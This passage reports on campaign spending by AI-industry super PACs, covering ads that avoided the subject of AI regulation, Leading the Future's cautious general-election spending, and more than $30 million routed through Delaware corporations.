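The advertisements often avoided the subject of AI regulation. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. One praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The industry apparently saw little advantage in asking voters to support lighter rules for AI.

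Leading the Future was much more cautious in the general election. It had spent $7.4 million on those races by October 26 and reported $34 million in cash across its network. Only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge took this as a sign that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. That is probably part of the reason, but backing likely winners in safe seats is also a cheap way to gain goodwill in Congress. The money left over can go to lobbying or the next election.

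Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which made it harder to see who was doing the work. A campaign-finance watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.
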